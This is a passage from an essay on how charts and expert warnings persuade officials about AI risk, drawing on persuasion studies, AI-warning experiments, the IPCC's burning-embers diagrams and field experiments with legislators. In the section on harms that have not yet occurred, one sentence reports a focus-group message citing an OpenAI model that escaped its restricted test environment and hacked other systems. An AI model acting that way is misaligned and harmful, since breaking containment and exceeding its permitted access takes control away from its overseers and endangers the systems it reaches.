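An official with no prior view who saw a time-horizon chart would probably come to believe that AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. The temperature experiment suggests that the chart would establish this better than a dense page of text. It is much less clear that the chart would make the official more worried. Participants in Pandey's and Heyer's studies read an argument for a particular conclusion along with their charts. A time-horizon chart on its own includes no such argument, and an official could just as easily conclude that the country should invest more in AI.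 In Markant's study, people's attitudes to unions were less settled than their attitudes to vaccination and changed more, but not in a consistent direction. A campaigner who wants the official to draw a particular conclusion has to argue for it, and a chart may have little advantage over text in supporting that broader conclusion.

A firm view about the facts is different from a firm view about policy. If an official is convinced that AI progress has stalled, Nyhan and Reifler's results suggest that a clear upward line would often correct this, even if the official has a political reason to resist. Markant's results are less encouraging, since people with strong attitudes moved only part of the way. The two findings are compatible because Nyhan and Reifler measured how many people got the direction right, while Markant measured how close people came to the actual relationship. The official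 might accept that AI is improving but still think it is improving slowly.

An uncertainty band could give such an official another reason to hold back. In Markant's study, people with strong attitudes resisted contrary data more when the scatterplot showed a range of plausible relationships, although statistical models without this effect fitted the results about as well. But leaving out the band would be a poor solution, because an official who later learned how uncertain the estimates are would have good reason to distrust whoever presented them.

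The chart will probably not change the mind of an official who firmly opposes regulating AI, even one who accepts every point on it. Some opponents would question whether the test tasks resemble real work. Others would agree that progress is fast and treat that as the reason not to slow it down, perhaps because they fear falling behind another country.

The exception is an official whose opposition depends on the mistaken belief that the chart corrects, like the partisans who had overestimated their opponents' extremism. An official who opposes new rules because they think AI has stopped improving would lose their main reason on seeing a steep rise, but one who opposes them because of the cost to business would not. It therefore makes sense for a campaigner to ask what the official's objection is before deciding whether to bring a chart.

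## How an expert warning works on its audience

An expert warning includes a judgement of danger, which a trend chart leaves out, and the audience has to take that judgement largely on trust. The 2023 extinction statement has famous names, a long list of signatures and a comparison that shows how bad the outcome would be, but no probability and no specific request. Psychologists have studied each of these features, mostly in messages about health and climate.

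### Who is speaking

In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on questions such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. They attributed the same article to a trusted source, such as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for some students and to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, for others. Opinions moved towards the article's position in a net 23% of cases with a trusted source and 7% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. If officials respond the same way, a famous signatory helps most when the decision comes soon after the warning.

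AI scientists start at a disadvantage when they issue warnings. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025, in which respondents trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI research is producing dangerous unintended consequences. This distrust is odd because people who hold this belief already agree with much of what the scientists are warning about.

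Trust in an expert also depends on who employs them. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger AI rules, asked US adults whom they trust for guidance on AI safety, university researchers were among the trusted sources, though one in five adults trusted nobody. Company leaders are trusted less. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82% of US voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Believing an executive's warning is different from trusting that executive to regulate, but the figure suggests that many people would question the executive's motives.

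Speakers can be more persuasive when they seem to argue against their own interests. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded people far better when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. A chief executive who warns that the company's product could kill people might gain credibility in the same way, but only with listeners who think the warning is bad for business.

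### How many experts agree

People often treat agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right, and *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* cites research showing that people prefer the combined judgement of several experts. In the gateway belief model, learning that scientists agree changes what people believe and worry about, and these changes then increase their support for action.

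In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the model with 1,104 Americans. Some read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Their estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, and a statistical analysis linked this rise to changes in belief and then to support for action.

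Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that the last steps did not appear in the experiment, since people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. A much larger test of 10,527 people in 27 countries, published by Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues in 2024, supports a middle position. Consensus messages raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised belief in climate change and worry about it by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. They had no direct effect on support for public action.

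A consensus message teaches people that experts agree, but it has less effect beyond that. It might have more influence on an official who has no view yet, since many study participants had already heard about climate change for years.

AI campaigners have a more basic problem because they have no equivalent of the 97%. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the public, and the experts rated AI as less risky than the public did. A full count of AI researchers' views could therefore reassure an official. A list of signatures avoids this problem, but it shows only how many people signed, and an official could fairly ask how many would have refused.

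### How likely they say it is

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

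The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, tried to prevent misreadings of its probability terms by defining them. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the definitions on the public in 24 countries. People read the IPCC's sentences as implying probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the pattern was much the same across 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside the word reduced the misreading but did not eliminate it.

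This kind of misreading makes strong warnings sound weaker and weak ones sound stronger. An official who reads that a disaster is "very likely" may imagine a chance of about 70%, while one who reads that it is "unlikely" may imagine a chance several times higher than the expert had in mind. AI warnings mostly concern unlikely events. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. "Experts consider extinction unlikely" and "experts see a one-in-twenty chance of extinction" are both fair summaries of that figure, but a minister would probably react to them differently.

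The extinction statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. But an official who agrees with it still doesn't know whether the signatories fear a 1% chance of extinction or a 50% one.

### How bad it is, and what to do about it

A warning of extinction is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified three ways frightened audiences defend themselves: they stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget and play down the threat.

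Later evidence is more favourable to fear appeals. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples from earlier studies, with 27,372 people in total. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a small but reliable effect, and the researchers found no conditions under which the appeals backfired. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people that they could do something about the threat. Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting screened for a disease, than for repeated ones.

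*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the extended parallel process model, in which people who feel threatened and see a workable solution try to control the danger. Those who see no solution try to control their fear instead, usually by rejecting the message.

Frightening people is much easier than getting them to act. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people. The messages frightened people a great deal (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on how they drove in laboratory tests. Only one of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured behaviour, and in that one, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

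Applying this to officials takes some guesswork, because most fear appeals concern the listener's own body and recommend something the listener can usually do. A legislator cannot prevent an AI disaster alone, but can propose an amendment or vote for a bill, and fear appeals seem to influence one-off acts like these best. The 2023 statement doesn't recommend any such act. Judging by Tannenbaum's results, that is a serious omission for a text that mentions extinction, although it probably made signatures easier to collect.

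Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war may lead some people to reject a warning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study of people who rejected the statement, suggests that some may have done so because they did not find the comparison credible. They might still consider AI a large risk in absolute terms.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three studies in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British, to read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits, or to read none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study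 and 0.25 in the third. These increases are modest, but people had read only five headlines with a few lines of text each. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports the closest comparison of a story with statistics, an experiment led by Tabi Ward. Each of 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia read about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons, through either the story of a single victim or figures on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the story raised it more, and readers found it more vivid. The difference was tiny (a coefficient of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.03), so this is weak support for choosing stories over numbers. The statistics were also sentences about how many people were affected, not a trend, and the stories were not expert statements.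 The most compelling text described an imaginary victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, so a harm can seem vivid even if it hasn't happened.

Other researchers have asked which warnings make people want to act, and found that warnings of extinction do badly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk had the lowest average score. This method only ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that such messages do have one. The study also comes from organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, though that gives them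 no obvious reason to want extinction messages to score poorly.

A randomised trial in Britain had a similar result. According to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, in March 2026 Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Part of the gap may exist because it is easier to be angry about a data centre that somebody chose to build nearby than about a disaster that nobody wants.

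These results are relevant to persuading officials mainly because voters influence them. Campaigners who want thousands of people to write to their representatives should probably not open with extinction. This doesn't necessarily apply to private briefings, and ControlAI won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians with a text about extinction risk.

A warning's effect also depends on how much the listener already knows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and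 none raised it. The evidence is weak because the audience had chosen to come and there was no control group, but most officials' knowledge of the subject is probably closer to the newcomers' than to the experts'.

### When experts disagree in public

Even a small amount of visible dissent can weaken public support for action, according to research cited in the 2015 gateway belief paper, *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*. The paper describes studies in which news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Climate scientists can answer that such coverage is misleading, but AI researchers usually cannot because they really do disagree with one another.

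Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so the survey cannot show that learning the arguments would change the sceptics' minds.

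Officials rarely need experts to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 2% and another at 20%. A government that would pay for safety testing to avert a 2% risk does not have to decide which expert is right. This reasoning fails when a prominent expert puts the risk near zero, as some do.

Some evidence also suggests that people lean towards caution when warnings conflict. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports on two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants who faced contradictory disaster warnings tended to follow the more severe one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. However, leaving home for a night is much less disruptive than restricting a major industry, and officials also have to consider how much they would regret a needless law.

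### When the harm does not arrive

Audiences can tire of repeated warnings. In a 2009 study of US tornado warnings, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that tornadoes killed 12–29% more people in regions where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Nobody has comparable data for AI, and the polls conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation surveys in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe such concern as steady at around 60%.

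Whether a quiet period discredits a warning depends on what the expert predicted. If an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over thirty years, three uneventful years are almost no evidence against the forecast, because they had a 99% chance of happening even if it was right. If another expert gives a 50% chance within three years, the same quiet period halves the odds that this expert was right rather than a sceptic who expected nothing. A quiet period cannot discredit a warning that gives no date or probability, but an official may reasonably consider that a flaw in the warning.

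Stating the probability also seems to protect trust. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to treat roads for ice, using forecasts that were sometimes wrong. Adding the probability of freezing made people more likely to follow the advice, while slightly reducing false alarms had little effect.

A warning about harm that has not happened can also draw on smaller incidents that have. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups where participants rated messages moment by moment. The most effective sequence began with current problems such as job losses, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. The groups were small, and the finding applies to US voters on the left and right, not to officials.

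### The charge of hype

Some critics say that company leaders talk up the danger of AI because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from the damage those products already do. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". The critics are making claims about both the leaders' motives and the effects of their warnings, and the evidence on each is different.

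The suspicion about motives is reasonable. A company that tells investors its technology could transform the world may not mind news reports that the technology could also end it, and large firms can often afford to comply with regulations that would ruin a smaller rival. But the charge does not fit everyone who signed. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google shortly before the statement appeared. An official who is worried about self-interest can set aside the signatories who work for companies and consider the rest. A claim made by someone with a motive to exaggerate may still be true, but it needs support from someone without that motive.

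*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build more powerful systems then made people more worried. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi directly tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, and found no consistent support for it. In their second study, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study did not reproduce it.

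That is a good answer for the public but a less complete one for governments, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold two inquiries in the same week. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A campaigner can reduce the conflict by asking for measures that would help with both kinds of harm, such as compulsory incident reporting. Such measures would also give a frightened official something specific to vote for.

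## Expert judgement drawn as a chart: the IPCC's burning-embers diagrams

Experts can also draw a warning instead of putting it into words. The best-known example is the IPCC's burning-embers diagram, a row of columns beside an axis showing global warming in degrees Celsius. Each column, or ember, represents one kind of climate risk. It is white at the bottom and blends gradually through yellow and red to purple as the temperature rises. These fiery colours gave the diagram its nickname.

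The colours stand for four levels of risk. White means scientists cannot detect any harm that they can attribute to climate change. Yellow (moderate) means they can detect harm and attribute it to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red (high) means severe and widespread harm, and purple (very high) adds problems such as irreversible damage and limits to how far people or ecosystems can adapt.

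The original diagram has five columns, which the IPCC calls "reasons for concern". They cover threatened systems (such as coral reefs), extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm between countries, total worldwide damage, and large-scale events (such as the collapse of an ice sheet).

Experts use their judgement to decide the temperature at which an ember turns red. They draw on hundreds of studies of climate impacts, but those studies don't determine the boundaries between the colours, even though the diagram looks like a chart of data. Its reliance on judgement makes it closer to the 2023 extinction statement than to METR's chart. Unlike the statement, however, it gives officials a scale showing how much worse the danger gets as temperatures rise.

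### How experts make a column

The IPCC's methods have varied, and the best documented are those for its 2019 report on climate change and land. Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues describe them in *Burning Embers* (2020). The IPCC team first reviewed more than 300 journal articles and entered the evidence in a shared database. They then agreed what each level of risk meant. A risk counted as moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land.

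Eight of the authors then judged the temperatures at which risk moves from one level to the next, in three rounds. In the first, each privately gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons. The group then saw all the answers without names. In the second round, the experts could revise their answers, and those who differed from the others usually went back to the literature. In the third, they discussed each transition with a facilitator until they agreed.

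The experts did not always agree easily. Their estimates for the stability of food supplies converged between the first two rounds for the lowest and highest transitions, but hardly at all for the transition from moderate to high risk.

The experts also state their confidence in each transition, from low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. They can often raise their confidence by widening the temperature range, but a wide range is less useful to officials. The IPCC's most recent full assessment gives two ranges for one transition, with more confidence in the wider one.

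Software can then draw the column from the temperatures at which each transition begins and ends. In *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) published these numbers for every ember since 2001. They also combined recent regional embers into one composite column, which shows the median level of risk at each temperature:

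| Warming above pre-industrial level | Median regional risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.6°C | Undetectable | White |
| 0.6–1.0°C | Rising to moderate | White to yellow |
| 1.0–1.5°C | Moderate | Yellow |
| 1.5–2.0°C | Rising to high | Yellow to red |
| 2.0–2.5°C | High | Red |
| 2.5–3.2°C | Rising to very high | Red to purple |
| Above about 3.2°C | Very high | Purple |

If the colours blend evenly, the column is one-fifth of the way from yellow to red at 1.6°C and halfway, at orange, at 1.75°C. Average warming in 2014–2023 was about 1.2°C, within the yellow. The Paris Agreement's temperature goals are 1.5°C and "well below" 2°C, so an official comparing 1.5°C with 2°C sees the whole change from yellow to red.

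This conveys a complicated judgement quickly, but the shading leaves some things out. The column is the same red at 2.0°C and 2.5°C, although the harm may grow considerably in between. The smooth blend could mean either that risk rises gradually from 1.5°C to 2.0°C, or that it jumps somewhere in that range and the experts do not know where.

### Drawing the first diagram

The first embers came from a much looser process. For his doctoral thesis, the geographer Martin Mahony interviewed 13 scientists who had worked on versions of the diagram. The diagram in the 2001 report had little research behind it. One author pointed to parts of the printed version where they had a few data points and others where they had none. Another said that they had "skilfully blurred" the colours so that nobody would read them as an on-off switch.

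They also argued about the colours. Early versions ran from green to red, like the "traffic light" diagrams other researchers had drawn around 1990, but the authors dropped green because readers took it to mean no risk. They also removed a blue patch that stood for economic gains from slight warming, because studies disagreed about whether there would be any. One economist told Mahony that the group ended up with more red than it had agreed on, because everybody was tired of fighting and assumed "nobody's going to take this seriously".

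Some choices were about looks. Mahony and Hulme (2012) report in *The Colour of Risk* that the diagram's authors ordered the columns so that the start of the yellow formed a rising diagonal. The order had no scientific basis, but it made the diagram look more like the climbing graphs that people associate with climate change.

### The picture that governments left out

The IPCC's next assessment, in 2007, updated the five reasons for concern in words but did not include an updated diagram. A small group of American authors had decided over dinner to propose one. By then it was too late for their chapter, so they offered it for the Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

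Governments discussed the diagram in Brussels in April 2007, at a meeting recorded in IISD's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), which Mahony quotes. Germany, Austria and Spain had asked for the diagram, and Italy supported it because policymakers already knew the 2001 version. Switzerland found it too vague. The United States asked for more time and suggested putting it in a later report. The next day, participants agreed to leave it out.

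Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, blamed the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Grist quotes a *New York Times* report that also names these four as the main opponents. According to Schneider, they accepted the written assessment and refused only the figure, saying it was too much of a judgement. He objected that the 2001 diagram had also been a judgement.

If he is right, four governments that were wary of climate policy expected a picture to have more influence than the same judgement in words. That would be useful evidence of what officials expected, though not of what the picture would have done. But there are reasons for caution. Schneider wanted the diagram included, some scientists also thought it too subjective, and opponents had a fair procedural point, since the underlying chapter did not contain it. At the same meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia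 also tried to remove a reference to "dangerous" interference with the climate from the text, so their objections were not limited to the picture.

Smith, Schneider and colleagues published the updated diagram in a scientific journal in 2009, in *Assessing dangerous climate change*. Two other journals had turned it down, and their reviewers had criticized, among other things, its subjectivity and a lack of clear support for the authors' decisions.

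### How the colours have moved

The burning-embers diagram returned to the IPCC's reports in 2014, with purple added at the top and a more systematic method behind it. Authors across the report identified 102 key risks, which the chapter's authors grouped and used to check where the colours should change. They still set the final temperatures by group consensus, and the formal rounds of private judgements began only with the 2019 land report.

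Experts have generally placed serious risks at lower temperatures with each assessment. Across the five columns, the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 diagram to 1.5°C in the update based on the 2007 assessment. The largest change was in the risk of events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In 2001 experts judged that this risk would become high at about 5.5°C, but by 2018 the figure was below 2°C.

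A graph of that decline would be striking, but it would show a trend in expert opinion. It matters whether opinion changed because of new evidence or because different people were judging. Only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant 2007 chapter had worked on its 2001 predecessor, so the turnover could have made a difference. Zommers and colleagues think new science explains most of the changes, though they acknowledge that they did not fully analyse the causes. For ice sheets, there is a specific reason to agree, because researchers had found evidence that the sheets shrank during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than before industrialisation.

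Definitions have changed as well. In 2014 the risk from extreme weather appeared at slightly higher temperatures than in the previous update. One probable reason is that the authors had started to require evidence linking the harm to climate change before colouring a column yellow. An official comparing the two diagrams might wrongly conclude that storms and heatwaves had become less worrying.

### Judgement that looks like measurement

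The main criticism of the embers is that colours on a temperature axis make opinion look like measurement. Mahony and Hulme argue that outsiders cannot see the reasoning behind the colours, so it is unclear exactly what the diagram represents. They give an example from 2004, when Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea treated the temperature at which each column turned red as a data point. From these points, the pair calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of "dangerous" climate change from about 45% to nearly zero. The first embers, published three years earlier, had used blurred colours to avoid exact thresholds.

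Defenders can reply that a well-documented judgement is easier to check than an ordinary expert warning. A critic of the 2019 land embers can find out how the IPCC chose the experts, what they counted as moderate risk and how far apart their first answers were. There is no comparable record of how each signatory of the extinction statement reached their view.

That defence is much weaker for the early diagrams than for recent ones. The IPCC published no numerical values for its embers until 2018, so researchers had to reconstruct the older values by measuring the pictures, which introduced errors of about 0.1°C. The diagrams that governments argued over in 2001 and 2007 were therefore the hardest to check.

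Publishing the numbers has already helped. While compiling their dataset, Marbaix and colleagues found that the figures for one transition in a 2018 ember, on how much carbon the open ocean absorbs, appeared inconsistent, and they left that ember out of their analysis. They also found that, for some embers, the reasons for a transition can be recovered only from records of the experts' discussions, if anybody kept them.

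Documentation also cannot show that the experts were right. Eight people who agree after seeing one another's answers may have learned from one another or just conformed, although conformity is less likely when the answers are anonymous. Zommers and colleagues mention groupthink and overconfidence as remaining dangers. Many of them had worked on the IPCC's reports, so they were partly reviewing their own method.

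A busy official is unlikely to read the documentation, and the colours alone can give the wrong idea of how much the experts know. Marbaix and colleagues found that the experts had low confidence in about 15% of transitions in the most recent set of reports. Most of these were transitions to very high risk, shown in purple, so the most alarming colour is often the least certain. Recent diagrams mark confidence beside the columns, but a reader has to look for it.

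Colour is also hard to read precisely. It came last in Cleveland and McGill's ranking of visual cues by how accurately people judge them, and where the embers' colours blend, there is no edge to line up with the axis. Jordan Harold and colleagues found that people perceive IPCC figures with many colours and densely packed elements as harder to understand. That finding concerns perceived difficulty in IPCC figures generally, so it does not show how often officials misread the embers.

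### What officials made of it

Governments' comments on the drafts offer some evidence of how officials, or the experts they consulted, read the first diagram. An American reviewer of the 2001 chapter called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and did not want it to guide policy. A German reviewer had the opposite complaint, that a black-and-white copy would suggest that serious effects begin only at 2–3°C, although corals were already bleaching and glaciers shrinking. Each reaction fit that government's existing approach to climate policy. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) adds that people have used the diagram to argue both for and against the idea that climate change becomes dangerous at a particular global threshold.

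The burning-embers diagram reached at least one head of government. In 2010 the economist Gary Yohe published a paper with a version for the United States, which included an extra column on national security that he developed with the Department of Defense. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, showed the paper to Barack Obama. This is good evidence that the diagram got attention at the highest level, but not that it led to a decision.

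The embers cannot have been the source of the 2°C limit, the world's main temperature goal, because the European Union adopted it in 1996, five years before the first embers appeared. The earlier traffic-light diagrams are a more likely source, since they put the red light at 2°C and their authors urged governments to stay well below it. The embers could still have helped to keep or tighten the limit. Zommers and colleagues write that IPCC reports informed the Paris Agreement's goal, but those reports contained thousands of pages of other evidence.

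A similar diagram of AI risks would need a measure for its axis. The IPCC chose temperature because it is linked both to harms that researchers have studied and to the greenhouse gases that governments can limit. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for AI, but no comparable body of research shows how much harm to expect from a model that can complete a week-long task. Experts would have to place most of the colours with very little data, as the IPCC did in 2001.

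## Experiments on officials themselves

Experiments on the public don't show whether people who weigh evidence as part of their job respond to it differently. A few researchers have tested officials directly. The experiment most relevant to charts took place at COP21, the 2015 climate conference that produced the Paris Agreement.

### Climate negotiators and model forecasts

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues individually interviewed 217 people at the COP21 climate conference (*COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, 2017). The interviewees came from more than 100 countries, and about half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

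Each participant first estimated how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100 if countries kept their existing pledges. The median estimate for less than 2°C was 8%. The interviewer then described a scenario in which emissions stayed roughly constant through the century, and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. Participants gave the four probabilities again, assuming that scenario.

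Everyone saw the predictions as a box plot, in which a box covers the middle 90% of predictions and a line marks the average. A random third saw only this plot. Another third also saw a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside the box, and the rest saw a dot for every model.

About 19% of participants adopted the forecast almost exactly and 61% moved towards it, while 18% did not change their answers. Most of the changes were small. The average distance between participants' answers and the forecast, on the researchers' measure for comparing two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.41 to 0.32, or by about a fifth.

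Bosetti and colleagues argue that anybody without private knowledge of the models should simply have adopted the forecast. That is a demanding standard, since an official might reasonably suspect that the 30 models share some errors. But the researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had prepared for months to play delegates in a simulated negotiation, and the students moved further. They started from similar beliefs, yet a quarter of them adopted the forecast almost exactly. (The paper's main text mentions 140 students, while its published methods section counts 113.)

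Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move towards the forecast than those who saw only the box, except in their estimates for warming above 4°C. The format made no significant difference among the students. Policymakers found all three formats about equally credible, so the dots probably did not work by making the forecast seem more trustworthy. The result is fragile because only about 70 policymakers saw each format, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecast.

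Bosetti and colleagues suggest three reasons why policymakers held on to their earlier views:

- **Confidence.** Policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were, with a median of 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale. Among those who were not negotiators, the more confident ended up further from the forecast. Negotiators stayed far from it whether they were confident or not.
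- **National positions.** Negotiators may hesitate, consciously or not, to give a number that conflicts with their country's position. They did end up further from the forecast than other policymakers overall. However, negotiators from vulnerable countries, emerging economies and high emitters were no further from it than their colleagues who were not negotiating, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
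- **Answering an easier question.** The interviewer asked how much warming would follow from one path of emissions. Some participants may instead have answered how much warming they expected, taking into account whether they believed countries would follow that path. If so, they were not really resisting the climate models.

The experiment had no group that read the forecast in words alone, so it cannot show whether charts persuade policymakers better than text. It also tested a forecast for a single year, not a line rising over time. Some of the participants counted as policymakers may not have been officials, because participants could describe themselves in the questionnaire as researchers, journalists or representatives of campaign groups.

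For AI, the nearest equivalent to the most successful format would be a chart showing each forecaster's prediction separately instead of a single shaded range. METR's chart also has separate dots, but each is a measurement of a different AI model, so they do not show how much forecasters agree.

### Emails about AI policy

The experiment by Schiff and Schiff on US state legislators is the only one of these that concerned AI. Working with an AI think tank, they randomly assigned six versions of an email. Each version contained a story, factual information with fact sheets, or a basic description of the think tank, and presented the issue as one of either economic and international competition or ethics and social harm. One story was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

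Stories drew at least as much engagement as expert information, and legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics, regardless of party. The 34% increase from stories is relative. If 5% of offices had responded to the basic email, for example, stories would have raised the rate to only 6.7%.

Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "persuasive", but they measured attention. Someone who opposes AI regulation might click to find out what its supporters are planning.

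The experiment also did not vary whether the fact sheets contained a graph, so it is not evidence about charts. But the result gives campaigners a reason not to assume that a technical subject needs technical material.

### Briefings in a state legislature

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) measured what legislators did after they received information. He worked as an intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, in an unnamed US state. He met 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, nearly all in person, and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. The briefings covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He could then compare support for the same bill among legislators he had briefed on it and those he had not.

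Legislators signed on to 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about four points, but it is a large increase for a short conversation and a printed summary.

The results for one bill suggest that the meetings did more than remind legislators that the bills existed. The bill contained a drafting error that the briefings pointed out. Legislators who had heard about the error were 16 points less likely to sponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. A simple reminder should have raised support. However, this result comes from a single bill, and if Zelizer briefed about a quarter of the legislators on it, as the design implies, the gap in votes amounts to roughly three people.

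The briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree. Those whose general politics made them unlikely to support a bill did not become more favourable to it, so the information widened the gap between the two groups. The information also spread between legislators who shared an office. Using data from this experiment and a second one a year later, Zelizer estimated that having a briefed officemate had nearly 80% as much effect as being briefed.

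This is encouraging for anybody who wants to persuade legislators with information, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Helping veterans is popular with both parties, no lobbyists represented veterans' groups in that state, and Zelizer worked for a group that legislators trusted. In the later experiment, a staff member's briefing won support and an outside advocate's did not, which suggests that a campaign group could not count on the same result. AI regulation also has well-funded opponents who would give their own briefings.

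### Matching researchers with congressional offices

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* describes a more intensive approach, which Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested in 2019 with 96 offices in the US Congress. Their programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, asked about half of the offices, chosen at random, what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who could answer their questions. The other offices received research-based material that was already public, the kind of document that campaigners often send.

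After about six months, offices in the programme rated research 7% more highly as a way to understand issues, but not significantly more highly for designing policies or defending positions they already held. They were also about 23% more likely than comparison offices to introduce a child or family bill that referred to research. The programme did not affect whether offices introduced child or family bills at all.

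That is a real change in behaviour, but a bill could count as using research if it only called for a new study. A legislator could also cite research to support a policy that most researchers oppose. The trial shows that outside experts can influence how Congress writes bills, but it does not show that they can get Congress to adopt a particular policy.

### How officials weigh new results

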